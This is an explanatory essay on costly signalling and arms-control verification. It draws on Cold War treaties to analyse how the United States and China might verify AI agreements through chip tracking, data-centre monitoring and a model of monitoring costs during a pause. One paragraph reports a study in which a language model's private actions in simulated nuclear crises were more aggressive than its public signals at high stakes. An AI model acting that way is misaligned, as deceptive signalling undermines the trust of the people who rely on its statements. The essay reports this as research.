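Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties:

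- The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today must still matter after AI has made the sender far stronger. A sum that hurts now might be trivial to a much richer country. Good behaviour under pressure from other states also says little about behaviour without it.
- The type-shift problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive, because its leaders change or because power changes what they want.

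Their model quantifies the second difficulty. Suppose that domination by A would mean a loss of 40 for B. B will refrain from attacking only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is at most 10/40, or 25 percent. If the chance is higher, B attacks even if B is certain that A's present leaders are sincere.

Restraint is easier to show if B is unsure that the advantage will ever exist. If B thinks A has only an even chance of obtaining it, then by the same arithmetic B can tolerate a 50 percent chance that A turns aggressive. If B puts the chance of the advantage at 25 percent or less, it has no reason to attack however aggressive A may become. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than their hardest case. A leader who boasts that AI will bring lasting dominance may therefore do harm even without sounding hostile, because the boast makes rivals more certain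 that there will be an advantage to fear.

Some measures of restraint could have the same effect. Patell and Guest suggest, for instance, giving Congress more oversight of secret programmes for weapons developed with AI. That could reassure an adversary about how the United States would use such weapons, but it could also lead the adversary to think the weapons were close to completion.

They treat diplomacy as a complement to costly measures. Repeated talks give a rival some evidence about American aims, though private assurances remain cheap talk. Diplomats can also point to shared gains, such as progress against disease, and negotiate the costlier commitments. Regular meetings also let each side check whether the other still believes its assurances and whether the other's aims have changed. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could do all of this, but it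 would not by itself prove that either government is restrained.

### Kennedy's two messages in 1963

President John F. Kennedy tried a small unilateral step in 1963, while still speaking harshly about communism. On 10 June, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he asked an audience at American University to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a nuclear test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

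Soviet newspapers published the speech, and the authorities stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments signed the hotline agreement.

Six days later Kennedy spoke in West Berlin. He said that some people thought the West could work with the Communists, and he told them to come to Berlin. Khrushchev remarked that the speeches in Washington and Berlin might have come from two different presidents. Yet on 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow later that month, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

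The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American officials wanted about seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The governments therefore reached an agreement despite Kennedy's contradictory words, but only on the kinds of tests that did not require inspections.

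Kennedy's approach resembled a plan that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule and invite its rival to respond, without requiring a response. The steps should be easy to check and should not weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the rival responded in kind, larger steps would follow. If it took advantage, the first side would resist and then return to conciliation.

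In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a partial test of such ideas. He noted that the Soviet Union answered American gestures with its own, and that negotiated agreements followed. Because the early steps were largely symbolic, he argued that they worked mainly by reducing psychological tension. On his reading, friendly gestures can change a rival's attitude even when an insincere government could easily have made them.

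The halt to atmospheric tests required the United States to give up little. It had finished its latest series in November 1962 and could resume testing if the Soviet Union did. A government planning to exploit Soviet restraint could have made the same promise, so the promise did not meet the separation condition. Khrushchev's announcement about bombers was also weak evidence, because the Soviet Union was relying increasingly on missiles.

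Other causes could explain the treaty without any change in trust. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty and was working on its own bomb. Above all, he had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy gave his speech, so the speech cannot have caused them. The speech may still have made an agreement easier by showing Khrushchev that Kennedy would defend one in public.

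The treaty was politically harder for Kennedy than the speech, because he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. To win over the military chiefs and sceptical senators, he promised to run a vigorous programme of underground tests and to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy secured a limit on testing partly by promising to keep competing in other ways, and both countries went on testing underground.

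### Why the same signal persuades some people and not others

The separation condition describes what a rival should infer, but people draw different conclusions from the same sacrifice. In survey experiments on reassurance, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019, *The Price of Peace*) found that costly signals most changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, and so pushed opinions further apart. An American concession on AI might thus strengthen the case of Chinese officials who already favour talks, while their suspicious colleagues dismiss it as a trick.

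A record of keeping promises can also mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Claude Sonnet 4's actions usually matched its signals when the stakes were low but were more aggressive than its signals when the stakes were high. This is evidence about language models, not governments, but it illustrates the danger in Kydd's account that a first step may be too small to distinguish a trustworthy state from an exploiter.

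Evidence on whether public promises of restraint constrain governments is more encouraging. Takei (2025), in *International reputation costs and assurances*, concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make such promises credible. Patell and Guest cite this result but doubt that audience costs would restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The two positions are compatible, since a government that still needs other countries has more reason to protect its reputation than one that could dominate them.

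Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. They found support for this argument in a nationally representative survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China.

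A rival has little reason to give in to a threat if it expects punishment anyway. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and examines it in the nuclear negotiations with Iran. The same problem could arise if Washington used chip controls to press China to limit its AI development. Beijing would have good reason to expect the controls to continue if it refused, but less reason to expect Washington to lift them if it agreed, especially while American officials said their country had to stay ahead.

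## Arms control during and after détente, 1969–1987

In April and May 1972, under the same leaders and during the same thaw, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and two agreements limiting nuclear forces. The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban from the day it took effect but largely kept to the nuclear limits. Satellites let the United States count Soviet missile silos but not see what scientists were growing in laboratories.

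### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and led to two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred nationwide defences against missiles. A state that could stop most of its rival's missiles might hope to strike first and survive the reply, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two small defended areas. A 1974 protocol cut this to one, with 100 launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers each side had on land and in submarines for five years.

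Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. Silos take many months to build and stay in one place. The agreement did not limit spare missiles in warehouses or the number of warheads on each missile, because satellites could not count either. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to a single missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Each country's stock of long-range warheads more than doubled during the decade, although both obeyed the freeze on launchers.

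Each side checked the other by "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites and radars. The Interim Agreement (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021) banned both sides from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately hiding weapons from it. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also banned interference, and Garwin and Sagdeev, in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty*, credit that treaty with setting the precedent. The rule on hiding weapons exempted existing building practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue. Any other deliberate concealment was itself a breach, so a government could complain about a suspicious cover without proving what lay under it.

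The United States and the Soviet Union took complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that also dealt with "ambiguous situations", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Washington and Beijing have announced no similar body for AI.

The tone of 1972 was less friendly than the signing ceremony suggested. Less than three weeks before it, Nixon had ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese harbour where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Brezhnev went ahead with the summit against the wishes of some colleagues. Afterwards the US Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress he could support the agreements only if it funded a new submarine and a new bomber. Still, under the agreements the United States abandoned a missile-defence site it had begun building in Montana, and both countries gave up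 the option of defending their whole territory.

The Soviet Union committed the worst breach of the ABM Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which American satellites spotted under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, because an inland radar could help guide a nationwide defence. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The Soviet Union never finished the radar, which could not have defended the country by itself, so Washington had years to respond, and this allowed the treaty to survive the breach. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

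### The Basic Principles

On 29 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a declaration about how the two countries should behave. They promised to base their relations on "peaceful coexistence" and to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, Moscow drafted the text and Washington accepted it without significant changes. *Superpower Diplomacy* considers that the declaration glossed over the two sides' conflicts and was bound to disappoint.

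The two governments interpreted the document differently. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence meant that states avoided war while the struggle between capitalism and socialism continued, including through aid to revolutionary movements abroad. American officials emphasized the words about unilateral advantage, which they took as a promise of restraint in places such as Africa and the Middle East. In February 1973, Georgi Arbatov, the Soviet expert on America, wrote that the document essentially formulated principles of international law (Arbatov, in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). But it set no obligations that either side could verify and created no body to settle disputes about its meaning.

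This vagueness made the declaration easier to sign. Brezhnev could show his colleagues that Washington accepted the Soviet Union as an equal, even while American aircraft were bombing a Soviet ally. Nixon could show voters a code of conduct in an election year. For a more precise text, the two leaders would have had to agree on whether Moscow could arm a guerrilla movement, and they probably would not have. The missile limits may not have needed the declaration, because separate negotiators had been working on them for two and a half years.

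The quarrels began in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. American critics said that Moscow had known of the attack and had broken its word by not giving a warning. Soviet officials complained that Washington then shut them out of the peace talks, which looked to them like a search for unilateral advantage. In 1975 the Soviet Union sent arms to one side in Angola's civil war, and Cuba sent troops. Moscow read the declaration as permitting this, but many Americans considered it cheating, and in March 1976 President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente". Carter was repeating a five-year-old argument when he complained about détente at Annapolis in 1978.

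The two countries would have competed in Angola even without the declaration, but it added a sense of betrayal because each side assumed that the other had understood the words as it did. Wang Yi's definition of "fairness" in September 2026 also ruled out one-sided advantage, and it could cause a similar quarrel.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and over the next few years the country destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters. This backed the announcement with action, but a government that planned to cheat could have done the same, because the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. American officials thought the weapons had little military use, and the country still had its nuclear forces. It also kept a defensive research programme, which needs much the same equipment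 and skills as a weapons programme.

Soviet officials were not persuaded. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research centre. He complained of the visit's "superficiality" (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

In 1969, Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site checks. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Under the final text, a state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

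By then the Soviet leadership had ordered a great expansion of its own biological weapons programme. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) dates the decree to 1971 and puts the programme's eventual size at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

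Zilinskas attributes the 1971 decision largely to Soviet biologists. They had fallen far behind the West and knew the leadership would fund weapons more readily than medicine. The best connected of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new germs. The general staff wanted any technology the Americans might have, and the chance of being caught seemed small.

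Zilinskas also repeats a remark attributed to Brezhnev at a 1971 Politburo meeting, that communists had to "string along with the capitalists" for a while before returning to a more aggressive policy. If authentic, the remark sounds like an exploiter's plan, but Brezhnev was defending détente to sceptical colleagues and had reason to make it sound like a trick.

### Did American deception encourage the Soviet programme?

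While Nixon was publicly giving up biological weapons, American intelligence was secretly feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a historian and former CIA analyst, described how the reports reached Soviet military intelligence, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet officer working for the Americans. He argued that they may have encouraged the Soviet programme. An intelligence officer would naturally believe a stolen secret over the president's speech.

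The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, in slides from the University of Maryland (2013), dates the deception from about 1965 to the middle of 1971. After Nixon's announcement, it began to include the claim that the United States was keeping a covert programme. When the SALT talks were well advanced, the FBI briefed a State Department group about the operation. One listener alerted the White House's National Security Council staff, and the operation then ended. It had been undermining a message that another part of the government badly needed Moscow to believe. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, points out that Washington then had no good way to retract the lie, because Moscow would hardly have believed a correction.

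Some evidence supports Garthoff's claim. The deception came just before the Soviet decree, and former Soviet weapons scientists remembered the KGB telling them in briefings that the Americans were doing the same work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, called the operation "a horrendous mistake". They thought it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that they also suggested it "may have led to" a large increase in work on anthrax.

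The evidence against a larger role for the deception is stronger. Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the scientists' 1971 memorandum, and none of his informants had heard of it. In 2016, Zilinskas listed six factors behind the Soviet decision and did not include the deception. Garthoff pointed to a step-up in Soviet work in January 1973, but by Leitenberg's dates the deception had been over for about 18 months and the expansion had already begun. The Soviet programme dated from 1928. The deception may well have helped supporters of the expansion win an argument, but there is no good evidence that it caused the expansion. Russia's military archives are still closed, so documents could yet change this judgement.

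Without inspectors, American intelligence made mistakes in both directions. It had little reliable information on Soviet biological weapons in the 1970s and missed the treaty violation. According to Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, a 1989 CIA review found that every major assessment from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated Soviet plans for strategic nuclear forces.

### From the "evil empire" to Reykjavik

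From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO replied with a deliberate mixed signal: it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and meanwhile the United States would negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. The Soviet Union refused to give up deployed missiles in exchange for American ones that had not yet arrived.

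Relations reached their lowest point in 1983. On 8 March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Later that month the first of the new missiles reached West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. American analysts disagreed about how frightened Moscow had been during the exercise. A CIA-led estimate in 1984 judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war, while a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the danger might have been serious.

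Reagan changed his tone in a televised speech on 16 January 1984. He called for a serious dialogue and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, discovering how much they had in common with an American couple. He also said that the United States had to stay strong, and it continued to deploy missiles. The Soviet government dismissed the speech as propaganda. In August, Reagan joked into a microphone that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes. Arms talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader.

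Gorbachev began with steps that he could reverse. In April 1985 he paused the deployment of missiles in Europe, and in August he stopped nuclear tests for about a year and a half, even though the United States kept testing. Earlier Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspections, but in September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, his government agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on Soviet soil and gave up the right to refuse them.

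At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to scrap all their long-range ballistic missiles. The meeting collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. But they had agreed in principle to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to allow inspections. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on those missiles separately from SDI, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban on them.

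### What the inspectors could do

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and its rules on inspection were far more intrusive than any the two countries had accepted before:

- Each side listed its missiles and the places where it kept them. Inspectors checked the lists soon after the treaty took effect and then watched the missiles being destroyed.
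- For 13 years each side could make surprise visits to listed sites, at first 20 a year, then 15 and finally 10. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country and named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take it there.
- Up to 30 inspectors could live outside one missile factory in each country and check what left its gates. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.
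- For up to three years, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and leave the missiles in view of satellites.

The inspectors were allowed to visit only the places on the lists. Washington had asked for wider access, including to suspicious sites anywhere, but it retreated in August 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to accept. American officials had realised that Soviet inspectors might then visit secret American plants and private contractors. A demand that looks like a test of a rival's sincerity can therefore be one that the state making it is unwilling to accept for itself. The total ban made up for some of the lost access, because once the destruction was complete, a single missile seen anywhere would prove a violation.

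By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The inspectors might not have found the new missile even if they had stayed, since Russia could have developed it at sites that were not on the lists.

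### Why Moscow changed course

American pressure explains much about the terms of the INF Treaty, which were close to Reagan's 1981 proposal. Washington had something to trade once its missiles were in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. But the Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and the same pressure produced no agreement under Gorbachev's two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko.

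Reagan gave the speech 14 months before Gorbachev took office, so its new tone cannot have been a response to him. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that the war scare helped cause the change in tone. A friendlier American president also made it easier for Gorbachev to justify talks to his own generals. Still, the speech by itself had very little effect on Moscow.

The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s and oil prices fell sharply in 1986, which gave Gorbachev a reason to want a cheaper rivalry. Economic trouble explains less about the INF Treaty, since intermediate-range missiles took only a small share of the military budget and a weak economy does not require a government to admit foreign inspectors. The change of leader fits the timing best, because Chernenko had faced the same American president, the same missiles and a similar economy, and had conceded almost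 nothing.

However, Gorbachev was deceitful about biological weapons in the same years that he was open about missiles. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that several of his most senior officials knew of the hidden biological weapons programme and discussed how to conceal it. Leitenberg says that Gorbachev himself lied about it to Western leaders. Leitenberg also found that by November 1986 the Politburo was setting a timetable for destroying the stockpiles, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors. Advanced research continued. The signalling models treat a leader's "type" as a single fact about him, so they do not account for a leader whose honesty varied with the weapon under discussion.

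### Did the superpowers return each other's acts?

Researchers have also looked for patterns across thousands of events. They score news reports of what one government did to another on a scale from very hostile to very cooperative, and then test whether one side's conduct helps to predict the other's. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used three sets of event data and a method called vector autoregression, which for two countries and monthly data looks roughly like this:

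A's conduct this month = a × A's conduct last month + b × B's conduct last month + chance

The number a measures inertia, or how far A carries on as before, and b measures reciprocity. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and B makes a single friendly gesture worth 10 points. A's conduct improves by 3 points the next month, then by 1.8 and then by about 1.1. If B does nothing further, the responses eventually add up to 7.5 points. If B looked only at the first month, it would think its gesture had mostly failed.

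Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated between 1948 and 1989, and that offering cooperation and then answering in kind was an effective strategy. They also examined policy inertia and six cooperative initiatives. In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they argued that measurement and specification errors had weakened earlier studies of great powers, most of which had also left out China. In *Great-Power Cooperation under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Goldstein examined the harder case in which great powers only partly return cooperation.

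Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, found reciprocity between many pairs of states. These pairs had more stable cooperation and were more likely to punish a hostile act, but also quicker to forgive a single one. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, used two sets of event data to estimate how much hostility each superpower would tolerate before it was likely to retaliate. If such a threshold exists, an insult below it may not damage talks.

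These studies count against the idea that rivals ignore friendly acts, but they provide less evidence about mixed signals. Many event studies combine a government's friendly and hostile acts into one net score, so a month with a generous offer and an equally strong threat looks the same as a month in which nothing happened. Two governments may also become friendlier at the same time because both are preparing for a summit, and this can look in the statistics like one responding to the other.

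### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Tone at the time | Costly acts | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Friendly summit during the Vietnam War | Both gave up nationwide missile defences | Satellites and a joint commission | Largely kept, with one illegal Soviet radar |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Friendly | None | None | Each accused the other of bad faith from 1973 |
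| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Friendly in public, with secret American deception until 1971 | The United States destroyed its weapons | Complaints to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Hostile in 1983, warmer from 1984 | Larger Soviet cuts, foreign inspectors on both sides | On-site inspection and satellites | Missiles destroyed by 1991, American accusation in 2014 |

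In the table, verification predicts the outcome better than tone does, but there are only four rows. The agreements that each side could check may have lasted because inspection deterred cheating, or governments may accept checks only on weapons they are already willing to give up. In that case, the Soviet Union might have kept the INF Treaty without inspectors and refused to sign a biological weapons treaty that had them.

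The table also leaves out talks that failed. Negotiations on cutting troops in Central Europe began in 1973, during détente, and ended in 1989 without a treaty. A fair test of how tone affects arms control would need to include such failures, as well as offers that governments never made because they expected a refusal. It would also need someone to judge the tone of each period without knowing how the talks turned out.

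## How mistrust changes the price of a verified AI agreement

Inspections that let a rival confirm a government is keeping an arms agreement may also show the rival how to attack that government. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to reveal cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain by attacking or building up its forces.

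### When no level of inspection is acceptable

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delayed payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × T − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the deal, T is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. A state that cheats loses S if it is caught. It also loses S if it succeeds, because the other state then sees the new weapons.

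Suppose that λ is 10 percent, S is 10 and k is 1. If T is 60, monitoring must have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If T is 80, the chance must be at least 67 percent. Suppose also that monitoring with more than a 55 percent chance of detection would expose too many military secrets.

```
T = 60    0% -------- 44% ===== 55% -------------------- 100%
                    minimum   maximum
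                    (a deal is possible from 44% to 55%)

T = 80    0% ------------------ 55% ..... 67% ---------- 100%
                              maximum   minimum
                              (no level is acceptable)
```

With the larger temptation, any inspection strong enough to deter cheating is too dangerous for the state that must admit the inspectors.

The nature of the weapon affects both limits. The minimum is higher for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian equipment, because inspectors have to look more closely. Other secrets kept at the same site lower the maximum. Sometimes states can meet the minimum with spies and satellites, without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses,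 while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their evidence comes largely from what officials thought at the time, and officials who opposed a deal for other reasons could also have cited the danger of spying.

Data centres are large and mostly civilian, which makes them easier to inspect than weapons laboratories. But they hold valuable secrets, including algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification tools could themselves serve harmful ends.

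### What inspectors would check, and how

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would check that a developer's declarations were true, including those about how it had trained its models and how they had performed in safety tests. They would also look for undeclared computing in known and hidden data centres. The study covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller violations could escape these checks.

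Inspectors can know where AI chips are without knowing what they are used for, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but AI has no comparable physical test, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

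*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. The table draws on these ratings and on the other verification studies of 2025 and 2026. "Only proposed" means nobody has yet built a version fit for checking a rival state.

| Object of the check | Means | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
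| Chips | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | Works today | Slow, costly and open to staging |
| Chips | Signal delays that reveal a chip's location | In development | Little use while chips are in transit or storage |
| Data centres | Satellite images | Works today for large sites | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Data centres | Jointly monitored entrances and cameras | In development, using existing equipment | Shows chips moving, but not their use |
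| Training runs | Power readings and cloud companies' records | Works today if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate evasion |
| Training runs | Devices that read traffic between chips | Only proposed | Could leak secrets |
| Training runs | Repeating part of a run from saved records | Only proposed | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Training runs | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Only proposed | Years from wide use |
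| Model tests | Tests in a data centre that both sides have checked | Only proposed | The developer could present the wrong model |
| All of these | Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | Works today | Depends on who knows and who will talk |

Even established verification methods can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but describes an alleged scheme to defeat it. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends that inspectors check people's credentials and make sure the machines run.

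Exporters could start checking chips' locations remotely within about a year, by one estimate. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server.

An AI agreement is harder to verify if a country hides its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites of that size need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if a government tried to hide them.

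By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites could not enforce such a limit, so the draft relies on gathering chips into monitored sites and tracking new ones from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. But they estimate that the owners of about a million existing chips may be impossible to trace.

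Cameras and guarded entrances could keep anyone from secretly adding or removing chips at a known data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up such joint monitoring in less than two years. Checking the computations themselves would take longer. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and the new chips would take about four more years to spread.

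Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited progress on verifying rules on AI weapons in the same period. The understanding between the United States and China about human involvement in military decisions therefore concerns one of the hardest areas to verify.

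### An agreement with a clock

Verification could also become more expensive after an agreement begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading state and a trailing state stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The trailing state starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

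During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries' computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing state cheated later in the pause, it would catch up faster. The leader's time to respond therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, even though neither side has broken the agreement.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two states need and how much they would pay for. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If m is the average rate at which monitoring would catch a cheat, in detections per month, and w is the response window in months, cheating does not pay if:

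m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of detections per month. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither state would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, detections per month. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most either state would pay for | Payoff after monitoring costs (racing pays 1.0) |
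|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 57% | 1.64 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 months | 67% | 1.49 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | 80% | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 97% | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | 120% | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps a deal possible until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. If both states also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and a deal stays possible until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

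When the gap between rivals is smaller, they have less time before the trailing state catches up. If the trailing state were six months behind, had as much computing power as the leader, and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The two states could not sustain a deal at the original monitoring cost.

Gan assumed the payoffs and monitoring costs, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates therefore illustrate the mechanism, not how long a real treaty would last. When Gan replaced the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones in that scenario, a deal was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart its own programme even after detecting cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter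 cheating.

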